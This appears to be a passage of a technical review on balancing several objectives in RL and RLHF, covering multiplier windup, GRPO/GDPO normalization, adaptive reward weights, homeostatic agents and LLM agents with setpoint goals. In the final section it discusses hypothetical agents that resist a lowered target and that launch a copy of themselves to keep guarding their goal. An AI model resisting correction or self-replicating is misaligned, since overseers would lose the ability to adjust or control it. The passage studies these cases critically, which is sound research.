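Even ordinary RLHF usually contains one control loop. Training penalizes the model for drifting from its original version, and many implementations raise the penalty by a few per cent when the drift exceeds a target and lower it when the drift falls below it. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this penalty behaves like a Lagrange multiplier. Their methods add one more loop for each reward.

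In ξ-PPO, a tanh function keeps each weight between −1 and 1. A negative weight lets training lower a reward that is too high. The researchers found that weights could stay high after a reward had reached its target level, so they used very little momentum in the updates.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they applied ξ-PPO to Alpaca-7B. Their training had relatively few updates, and the squashed multipliers stayed high too long after the reward had reached its level. They clipped the multipliers to between −1 and 1 instead of squashing them.

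This is a form of windup. Suppose a reward is 0.1 below its level for 100 updates and then 0.1 above it, and the integral gain is 1. With the squashing function, the weight takes more than 90 further updates to fall to half its maximum, because the accumulated error has to shrink first. With the cut-off, the accumulated error stops growing at 1, so the weight takes only five updates to fall that far.

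Dai and colleagues report that, even with the cut-off, the score from their gold-standard model continued to change while the multiplier kept the reward near its level. Response length also varied more unpredictably than with any other method they tested. A controller can hold only what its sensor measures, and a reward model used as a sensor becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. For responses that stayed within the patterns of that data, the reward model agreed with the gold-standard model in 72% to 76% of comparisons. For other responses, which became more common as training went on, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%.

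These results come from a single reward model, so they don't test coupling between rewards. Dai and colleagues also used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, which steers the policy away from responses that the reward model can't evaluate. That method reached the highest gold-standard scores.

### Why a good average is not enough

In one All-PPO run published by Moskovitz and colleagues, both multipliers and both rewards swung widely throughout training. They warn that averaging can hide such swings, and that the problem is worse when a reward's level is near the middle of its range. The standard theory doesn't rule out such swings because, even under favourable assumptions, it guarantees only that the average of all the policies and multipliers visited during training converges to the solution.

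Developers, however, usually release the last model. Suppose half of the models saved during training refuse too many requests and the other half refuse too few. Their average may meet a safety limit exactly even though no single model does. A developer could keep them all and pick one at random for each conversation, but half of the conversations would get an unsafe model. Averaging the models' parameters is a different operation, and Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) rule it out for large models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

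Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple example to show how the last model can fail. With a single limit, let x be the policy's distance from the solution and y the multiplier's. Each responds to the other:

x ← x + a·y

y ← y − a·x

Here a is the step size multiplied by the strength of the link between policy and limit, and both updates use the old values. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), which is greater than 1 for any step size. At a = 0.1, a full cycle takes 63 updates, and each cycle is 37% larger than the one before. The values circle the solution, so their average over a cycle is much closer to it than the latest values are.

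The example has no damping. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the original model adds some, but Li and colleagues point out that it acts on the policy and not on the multiplier, so the usual conditions for convergence still don't hold.

Pandit and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight. They subtract a penalty proportional to any violation, and nothing when the limit is met. The correction is therefore either fully on or fully off, like a household thermostat, and it can't wind up because it doesn't accumulate error. They prove that if the penalty weight is large enough, the best policy under this penalty violates the limit by no more than a chosen amount. The required weight grows as the permitted violation shrinks, and in practice they use a moderate one. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the best policy. Human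 evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but the researchers had also replaced the model that scores harmfulness, so the result can't be attributed to the fixed penalty alone.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues keep the multiplier and add damping. Each iteration of their optimistic primal-dual method has two stages. The first predicts the next policy and multiplier using information from the previous iteration. The second makes the actual updates from the old values, using the predicted multiplier to update the policy and the predicted policy to update the multiplier.

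In the version for large models, the multiplier's update uses the present violation g and the previous one:

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

The second form is the violation plus its latest change. Summed over many updates, the violation terms give the accumulated violation and the change terms give the current violation. The correction therefore combines integral and proportional action with equal gains, much like the remedy Stooke and colleagues used for robots, except that here it acts on the logarithm of the multiplier.

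In the simple example with a = 0.1, applying this correction to both updates reduces the size of each cycle from 137% to about 73% of the previous one. Correcting only the multiplier has almost the same effect, as long as the policy is updated first and the multiplier's update uses the new policy.

Optimistic updates make the loops settle but don't decouple them, so the damping is much weaker for limits that overlap. The two robot limits with an overlap of 0.99 had eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. If a is 0.1 for one limit alone, it is 0.14 in the strong direction and 0.01 in the weak one. Each cycle in the weak direction then takes about 630 updates and is 97% as large as the one before.

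The convergence theorem needs three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The original model gives every possible response at least some small probability.

If training could assign any probabilities to the responses, and the step sizes were suitable, the last policy and multipliers would converge to the solution. A bound on their distance from it would shrink by a constant factor at every iteration. In the example that Li and colleagues give, the multiplier's step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of limits, so it is a third as large for nine limits as for one.

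A neural network can't represent every set of probabilities exactly. For networks, the theorem also assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters and that the error in each update is bounded. The last model then converges only to a region around the solution, and this region grows with the error.

Li and colleagues first tested the optimistic method on a problem with two possible responses, one of which had to have a probability of at most 0.3. The optimistic method converged, while the ordinary one diverged. They then used about 27,000 prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful while satisfying a limit on harmfulness. The optimistic method met the limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety.

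The large experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The researchers chose step sizes to destabilize the ordinary method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction helps at well-tuned settings. They used optimistic updates only for the multiplier and updated the policy with ordinary PPO. The title refers to several objectives, but the experiment had one reward and one limit, so no two limits could interfere with each other.

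### How adding rewards erases differences

Developers who add several rewards together often train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

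*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising a sum of rewards can hide how much better one response is than another. Take two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now satisfies both criteria instead of one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation acts as an automatic gain, which amplifies small differences and reduces large ones so that groups have the same spread.

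Their method, GDPO, changes the order of the calculation:

1. It normalizes each reward separately within the group.
2. It adds the normalized rewards for each response, with weights if the developer wants them.
3. It normalizes the sums again over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

After the second step, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, but they are now −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2. The third step rescales both cases together, which preserves the difference between them.

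GDPO doesn't recover every lost difference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses each total 1, two by satisfying only the first criterion and one by satisfying only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of normalized rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would make them nonzero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in the group.

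Another possible fix is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tested this on a task in which models learn to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. These are averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Accuracy | Responses in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
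| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. One probable reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When the responses in a group differed only in format, their advantages were therefore small, and the division would have amplified them.

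### Length against correctness

The rewards in a second task were in direct conflict. Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On problems from AIME, a demanding American competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the length limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
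|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five sets of problems and three models, training with GDPO gave higher accuracy than training with GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four, and the same accuracy in one. It led to fewer overlong responses in all 15. However, all three models were less accurate after training than before.

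With the smallest model, both methods earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The length reward rose first because shortening a response is much easier than solving a hard problem. Correctness later recovered, more so under GDPO.

The researchers tried to protect correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference, and the share of overlong responses didn't consistently rise or fall. The length limit clearly relaxed on the AIME problems only when the weight was 0.25.

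Changing the reward itself worked better. A response now earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses were too long. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% were too long. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of overlong responses, as expected.

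Adding a third reward can undo some of the gains from the other two. On programming problems, GDPO's pass rates with two rewards were higher than GRPO's on all four test sets. Adding a reward for code that runs without errors lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points, to about the same level as GRPO's. But errors also became less common, falling from 13.2% to 2.5% on one test set.

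### The gradient interaction matrix

The overlaps between gradients can explain why a modest change of weight may achieve nothing. The gradient interaction matrix has the entries Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ, like the matrix of overlaps between the robots' safety limits, but for rewards. A small training step of size s with weights wⱼ changes reward i by

s · (Gᵢ₁w₁ + Gᵢ₂w₂ + …)

The weights act like valve openings, and G is the gain matrix.

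Suppose that an easy reward has a gradient of length 3 and a hard one has a gradient of length 1, and that the two partly conflict:

| Effect of one unit of weight | On the easy reward | On the hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reward's weight | +9 | −1.5 |
| Hard reward's weight | −1.5 | +1 |

With equal weights, the easy reward rises at a rate of 7.5 and the hard one falls at a rate of 0.5. If the designer lowers the easy reward's weight to 0.75, the hard reward still falls, and it rises only when that weight is below two thirds. This threshold depends on the gradients, which change during training, so a weight that works at one stage may be too high or too low at another.

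Some methods recalculate the weights from these gradient interactions during training, which requires computing a separate gradient for each reward. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, consider this too computationally demanding for training large language models at scale and look for a signal that takes less computation.

### Weights that change during training

He et al. observe that models learn different rewards at different speeds. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward was only beginning to rise. Once a reward has levelled off, the remaining differences between responses are mostly noise, but they still enter the sum.

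For example, suppose four responses in a group score 0.97, 1.03, 1.00 and 1.00 on a reward the model has already learned, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a new one. Only the first response makes progress on the new reward, but its total of 1.01 equals the group's average, so GRPO gives it an advantage of zero. The second response gets the highest advantage because of noise in the old reward. GDPO can amplify this noise, since it scales every reward to the same spread, however small the original differences were.

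SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, the coefficients are about 0.02 for the old reward and 1.73 for the new one. The new reward therefore gets almost 99% of the weight, and the first response scores highest.

For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the coefficient depends only on the success rate. It is about 10 when 1% of responses succeed, 1 when half do, and 0.1 when 99% do. SAW therefore gives most weight to rewards the model rarely earns. This helps if those rewards are hard but learnable, but is harmful if the rare successes are errors in the reward.

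The measured gains are small. These are the overall accuracies on a tool-calling test:

| Model size | Algorithm | Fixed weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW was best in every row, but in all but one case its lead over the gradient-based weights was at most 0.2 percentage points. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, which reduces the noise in testing but not the variation between training runs. On the larger model, plain GDPO did worse than plain GRPO, so the advantage Liu and colleagues found for GDPO doesn't appear in every experiment.

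Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress more directly. They calculate how far each reward's average has risen from its minimum to its maximum, as a fraction s. They then multiply the reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where the designer chooses γ. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. At γ = 1, each weight is proportional to the reward's remaining distance from its maximum, which resembles proportional control with the maximum as the setpoint. (Dynamic Reward Weighting, by Lu and colleagues, is another method that Wang and colleagues list as adapting the importance of rewards during training.)

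This reweighting can make training discourage a response that it would otherwise encourage. Suppose an easy reward has reached 90% of its range and a hard one 50%. A response has normalized scores of 3 on the easy reward and −1 on the hard one. GDPO gives it a total of 2. With γ = 1, the reweighted total is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2, so training discourages the response. Wang and colleagues derive the exact value of γ at which the sign changes, about 0.68 here.

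They report higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems, with a gain of up to 5% on one AIME test. Each configuration in the main comparisons had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also note that nothing in the method guarantees that the model will keep what it has already learned, and that the model may be unable to reach a reward's maximum. If faulty scoring puts the top 20% of a reward out of reach, then at γ = 1 the reward's weight never falls below a fifth of its original value, even when the model has nothing left to learn.

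Neither SAW nor saturation-aware weighting stores anything from one step to the next, so their weights can't wind up the way a multiplier can. They also don't hold any reward at a chosen level. A safety reward close to its maximum gets less weight, even though the developer may most want to protect it then.

### Telling the failures apart

A falling reward can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

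| Failure | Typical pattern in training | Effect of smaller steps | More promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | A reward and its weight rise and fall repeatedly, with the weight lagging behind | Slower swings, which may or may not die out | Proportional or optimistic updates |
| Domination | One reward rises quickly while another stalls or falls | Same direction, only slower | A much lower weight, or an easy reward that depends on the hard one |
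| Lost signal | A reward stays flat although responses differ in it | None | Separate normalization of each reward |

With fixed weights, true oscillation is unlikely because training follows the gradient of a single reward, as it does for the shower agent. Repeated swings would suggest steps that are too large, noise or delay. Multipliers remove this protection because they change the weighted sum during training. GRPO, GDPO and the dynamic weighting methods weaken it because their normalization or weights depend on the latest responses.

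Some cases are hard to classify. In the mathematics experiment with the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate advantages, which would make it a case of lost signal. But the run ended at 500 steps, too soon to tell whether correctness would have recovered, kept falling or started to oscillate.

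## Learning agents with several bodily needs

An animal can have too much water as well as too little, and the same is true of salt, sugar and body heat. Physiologists call the regulation of such quantities homeostasis. An animal has to do much of this regulation with a single body, so moving towards water may take it away from food. Researchers have given this problem to learning agents, and compared agents that learn to meet all their needs jointly with agents that learn about each need separately.

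### Drive and its reduction

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave reinforcement learning the setpoints it otherwise lacks. Their theory describes an animal's internal state by N levels, such as blood sugar and temperature. Level hᵢ has the setpoint hᵢ*, and the drive D is a measure of distance from all the setpoints together:

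D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

A meal therefore rewards a hungry animal and punishes one that is already full.

The exponents n and m determine how the needs compete. Suppose that an animal's food level is 3 units below its setpoint and its water level 1 unit below, and that it can correct one unit of either:

| Exponents | Reward for food | Reward for water |
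|---|---|---|
| n = 1, m = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 2, m = 2 (ordinary distance) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 4.93 | 0.055 |

In the last row, food earns about 89 times as much reward as water, although the hunger error is only three times as large. A higher n makes the need with the largest error dominate. When m is above 1, an error in one need also reduces the reward for correcting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the same drink would earn a reward of 1 if the animal weren't hungry, 18 times as much as in the table. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, partly to match this competition in animals. For example, calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

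The theory also needs discounting, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal could spend a week close to starvation at no cost, provided it recovered afterwards. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the discounted drive lowest.

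An agent that learns this way can act before an error appears. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce an experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal.

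Any reward that does not come from reducing the drive shifts the level at which the agent settles. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, and their simulated animal settles above its setpoint. If the drive equals the squared error, each bite is one unit and the bonus is 5 per bite, an agent that looks one bite ahead would eat until it was 2 units over its setpoint.

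### One network or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents in a simulated grid world. Each agent had four needs, and the world had four resources, centred on the corners of a square. An agent could see the resources in the nine cells around it and could move one cell at a time. Each move raised its four levels by the amounts of the four resources in the new cell, while every level fell by 0.004. All four levels started at 0.5 and had a setpoint of 5. The agents learned during a single run of 30,000 steps, and the resources never ran out.

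Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The monolithic agent had one network, which learned from the combined reward with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, or modules. Each module received the same information as the large network, but its reward depended on only one need. The modular agent added the four modules' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest sum. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

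Learning agents usually need to make some random moves at first, or they may never discover anything better than their early habits. The monolithic agent performed better the longer this random exploration lasted, up to the maximum of 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best monolithic agents, or better, even with random moves cut to 1% from almost the first step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When the food module's values lead the agent to a new corner, the water module also learns what is there.

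The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the monolithic agent at first overshot its setpoints. The monolithic agent had started far below every setpoint, so it first learned to collect resources and learned little about when to stop. This overshoot differs from that of a badly damped control loop because the agent was still learning.

### A level stuck at 20

Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth need's level at 20, higher than either agent had ever encountered. The monolithic agent's other three levels were significantly disturbed and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other three levels close to their setpoints. This tests what control theory calls integrity, the ability of the remaining loops to work when one fails.

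The combined reward may explain much of the difference. When all four levels are 1 unit from their setpoints, correcting one of them lowers the drive from 2 to 1.73, for a reward of 0.27. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, its error is 15 and the drive is about 225. The same correction then earns 0.0022, about 120 times less. In the modular agent, that need's module earns a reward of 1 for the correction in both cases.

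*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) derives that, when drive equals ordinary distance from the setpoints, an agent gains less by correcting one need and loses less by overfilling it as another need moves further from its setpoint. A stuck need therefore weakens the monolithic agent's corrections to its other needs, whether those needs are too low or too high.

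A fairer comparison would train the single network on the sum of the four modules' rewards. Without a root over the total, a stuck need would leave the other rewards unchanged. The 2022 experiments don't include this agent, so they can't separate the benefit of four networks from the benefit of four separate rewards. The unfamiliar reading of 20 may also have disrupted the single network's choices. The modules received it too, but each could learn to ignore the other needs' levels because those levels never affected its reward.

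The failed module also did less harm than an integral controller with a stuck sensor, which would have kept increasing its output. The module's reward is the change in drive, which is always zero when the level is stuck, so further training should weaken the module's preferences among actions. However, the test covered only one need, with its level stuck at one value above the setpoint.

A later paper from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents adapted better when the environment changed during a run, and they were better at keeping their needs balanced as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes both advantages to the modules' built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the task. If these experiments used the 2022 reward formula, the combined reward may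 again have contributed. Under that formula, when N needs are equally far from their setpoints, a small correction to one need gives the monolithic agent only 1/√N of the reward it gives that need's own module.

### Competition for time

The four needs in the 2022 experiment were barely coupled. Each resource raised only its own level, so food never made the agent thirstier. The needs competed only for the agent's time, because it couldn't be in two corners at once.

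Even this competition was mild. Neighbouring resources were ten cells apart, so a tour of all four took about 40 moves. During a tour, a level that was not replenished fell by 0.16, or 3% of its setpoint. If the amounts of each resource across the grid add up to one, a single step at the resource's centre restores about that much. Apart from travel, each need then takes roughly one step in 40, so the agent could serve many more needs before it ran out of time.

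The result on growing numbers of needs therefore doesn't contradict May's limit on large coupled systems. If a new need has its own resource and affects no other level, it takes some of the agent's time but adds no coupling inside the body. The experiments also don't show how modules would handle a case like the two valves, where each correction directly disturbed the other quantity.

### Dithering

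An agent that switches between needs too readily can still fail because its needs compete for time. In this failure, called dithering, an animal changes its target so often that it satisfies neither need. In the related problem of *Buridan's ass*, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty stands stuck between food and water. *How the brain resolves conflicts between needs across time*, a Stanford dissertation, treats where and when the brain settles such conflicts as an experimental question.

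Suppose food and water are ten minutes apart. Hunger and thirst each grow by 1 unit a minute, and eating or drinking removes 10 units a minute. An animal that always attends to its larger need will leave the food as soon as its thirst exceeds its hunger. It walks for ten minutes, drinks until hunger is slightly larger, and walks back. It spends almost all its time walking, so both needs keep growing even though it always chooses the more urgent one.

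Persistence can prevent this. If the animal switches only when the other need is larger by a margin M, each stay lasts M/5 minutes:

| Margin | Length of each stay | Change in each need per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Grows by 20 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | Grows by 4 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 minutes | None |
| 25 | 5 minutes | Falls by up to 20 |

The margin works like the gap between a thermostat's on and off temperatures. A wider margin means fewer switches but larger swings. Thirst grows by 25 units between drinks with a margin of 25, and by 40 units with a margin of 100.

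Another remedy, also found in both animal behaviour and robotics, is to discourage switching, either with an explicit penalty for changing targets or through the effort of travel. The agent in Laurencon and colleagues' simulation tires as it moves. Past one level of fatigue it can't run, and past another it can't walk. When it sleeps, it must sleep for a minimum time, which is a simple form of persistence. A single learner controlling this agent learned to hold two resources near different setpoints, 1 and 2, by moving directly between their locations.

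Discounting also gives an agent some persistence during a journey. Suppose an agent stands between food and water that are ten steps apart, reaching either is worth 1, and each step of delay reduces this value by 10%. At the midpoint, a step in either direction leads to the same summed value for food and water. Once the agent has moved one step towards the food, another step that way gives a summed value of 1.21, while returning to the midpoint gives 1.18, so it continues. It can still leave after the first bite, when its hunger has fallen but its thirst hasn't.

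An agent that plans far enough ahead should avoid dithering without a special rule, because its expected reward accounts for how much both needs grow during the walk. The agents in the 2022 experiment had a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for only about a thousandth of its value. Their environment was also easy enough that frequent switching would have done little harm. The published curves are averages over 50 agents, so they would not show rapid alternation by any single agent.

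### Nutrients that substitute for each other

Real needs often interact inside the body. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to find red and blue food balls, each supplying one nutrient. The drive was the sum of the squared errors for the two nutrients, and a small penalty on joint forces discouraged wasted movement.

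The researchers gave the animals three kinds of metabolism. In the first, the two nutrients were independent. In the second, a surplus of one covered a shortage of the other. In the third, surpluses and shortages of the red nutrient didn't matter. Animals with independent nutrients chose the food containing whichever nutrient they lacked. Those whose nutrients could substitute for each other ate mainly when they were short of both.

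After training, the researchers replaced the two foods with a single mixture, so that every bite changed both nutrients in a fixed proportion. The animals then had two targets but could control only how much they ate. Suppose that the targets are 10 units of each nutrient and the food is 80% red. The three metabolisms lead to different compromises:

| Metabolism | Total eaten | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
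| Independent nutrients | 14.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Surplus covers shortage | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Only blue matters | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The simulated animals broadly followed these three patterns, which biologists have also observed in locusts. Coupling helped in the second case because the body could convert surplus red into the missing blue.

Yoshida and colleagues also varied the weights on the two errors. As they raised the weight on blue from 1 to 16 times the weight on red, animals with independent nutrients increasingly behaved as if only blue mattered, and their errors in red grew. In the example above, a weight of 16 would raise the total eaten from 14.7 to 31.3 units (25 of red and 6.3 of blue).

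Training on separate foods also caused the animals with independent nutrients to eat more than the best compromise required when mixtures were high in red. The researchers suggest that these animals had learned in training to collect blue balls when short of blue, and kept doing so even though the balls now contained mostly red.

### Where separate modules should do worse

Yoshida and colleagues trained only single networks, so their results don't show how modules would have handled these nutrients. The weakness of modules is that each module's values are calculated as if later actions will serve its own need, even though the modules share one body.

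*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives an example in which the method used by Dulberg and colleagues does not favor the better path. An agent chooses between two paths and then makes a second choice, with two kinds of juice counting equally. The best achievable value is 3.5 on the left path and 4.5 on the right, but the modules' combined value is 5 for both, so the agent chooses the two paths equally often.

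These values would arise if the left path ended in a choice between 7 units of the first juice and 3 of the second, and the right path in a choice between 1 unit of the first and 9 of the second. With a weight of one half on each juice, the best outcomes are worth 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right. But each module's estimate assumes that the agent will choose that module's juice, so both paths appear to be worth 5. A single network trained on the combined reward would learn that the agent can have only one of the two juices.

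This error grows as the agent gives more weight to later rewards. If only the immediate reward counts, adding the modules' values gives exactly the same choices as one network trained on the sum of their rewards. This holds even when an action has direct side effects, because the water module gives a lower value to an action that feeds the agent but makes it thirstier. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the monolithic agent best, but it also limited the modular agent's error. Their agents could also return to a missed resource later, whereas the juice task ends after two choices.

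Modules should therefore do worst when needs interact directly and the best plan takes many steps. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps to clear an infection. A temperature module would value starting a fever as if the agent will cool down immediately afterward, while an infection module would value it as if the fever will continue. The sum of these values would count both a short fever and a full recovery, even if the agent can't have both.

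One alternative is to train each module on the agent's actual next action instead of the best action for that module's need. This removes the false assumption that the agent will always act for that need, but it couples the modules through their shared behaviour. In Mahajan and Seymour's simulations, the agent's estimates for the first juice became corrupted when priorities shifted to the second, and the agent adapted poorly when priorities shifted back.

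Mahajan and Seymour propose a different kind of Q-learning, which penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy. Separately learned values can then be combined into an optimal policy, but they demonstrate this guarantee only for rewards combined by a softmax, which favours the larger reward, and not for a plain weighted sum. In its usual logarithmic form, with equal weights and a temperature of 1, a softmax scores rewards of 9 and 0 at 8.3 and rewards of 5 and 5 at 5, whereas an average would rank the second pair higher. The softmax can therefore favour the wrong outcome for an animal that needs both food and water. Mahajan and Seymour also tested a version that adds the rewards, and it too did better than adding ordinary Q-values.

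## Language-model agents told to keep several quantities at target

The simulated animals learned to regulate their needs by collecting rewards over many steps. A language model can attempt a similar task without such training by reading a description of the task and a report of the current levels, then replying with an action. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI agents should have goals of keeping several quantities at target, and has tested whether language models can pursue them.

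### The case for setpoints

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, begins with the danger of agents that maximise. If an agent earns reward for every paperclip it makes, it always gains from making one more, even if that harms everything else. A homeostatic agent has several goals, each with a setpoint or target band, and loses reward for being above or below it. The essay suggests a reward formula like the shower agent's, which subtracts a weighted squared error for each quantity.

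This reward penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally. With a weight of 1, being 10 units above or below a setpoint subtracts 100 points. But the penalty applies only to quantities included in the sum. Pihlakas suggests adding goals such as causing few side effects, which someone would then have to measure.

Pihlakas also expects the agent to stop working once it reaches its targets. The formula supports this only roughly, because an agent that has made 100 paperclips can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so another check still raises its expected reward slightly. A commenter on the essay imagines an agent that doesn't bother to check again because it finds effort unpleasant. That agent could easily launch a copy of itself without the aversion, and the copy would guard the paperclips tirelessly. Pihlakas replies that launching such a copy does have drawbacks, that the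 agent's other goals should count against it, and that homeostatic goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Squaring the errors helps keep the agent from pursuing one goal at the expense of the rest. Reducing an error from 10 units to 9 earns 19 points, while reducing it from 1 to 0 earns 1, so with equal weights the agent works on the goal furthest from its target. If that target is out of reach, the agent can keep working on it forever. Pihlakas acknowledges this and says that agents sometimes have to abandon a goal.

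The argument about human control is weaker. Pihlakas thinks an agent near its setpoints has little reason to resist new ones. This is true only if designers make the agent judge outcomes by whatever setpoints are in force at the time. Pihlakas assumes such a design, but it doesn't follow from having setpoints. If people lower the paperclip target from 100 to 50, an agent that still judges by the old target will score complying as 2,500 points worse, so it won't accept the change.

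None of these steps shows that regulation will be stable. The reward determines which levels are best, but not how the agent moves towards them. Both controllers in the two-valve example had setpoints, yet together they were unstable. Pihlakas's own list of open problems includes two failures of regulation. An agent may dither between food and drink, and several homeostatic agents may disturb one another's setpoints.

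### Tests on a small grid

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, describes nine test environments on a grid of five by five cells. In the simplest, the agent only collects food. In others it has to keep its food level, or both food and drink, within limits, sometimes while collecting gold and silver. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each. The comparison also included random moves, handwritten rules and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. These are average scores on maps that changed between episodes:

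| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

GPT-4o mini and the best trained agents collected food almost perfectly, but did no better than moving at random when they had to keep a level within limits. The handwritten rules show the task is possible.

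However, these scores don't show that the agents ate too much. GPT-4o mini's two scores on the tasks with limits exactly match the averages of several trained agents on a fixed map, which would make sense if neither GPT-4o mini nor those agents ever ate or drank. GPT-4o mini also had only one test episode per task, during which Pihlakas withheld the rewards.

### The BioBlue experiments

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised February 2026) removed the map, so the agent reads numbers and replies with numbers. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. After every step, the program gave the model the new levels and the rewards. Earlier exchanges stayed in the model's context, the text it can read when it replies.

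| Task | What the agent should do | Result |
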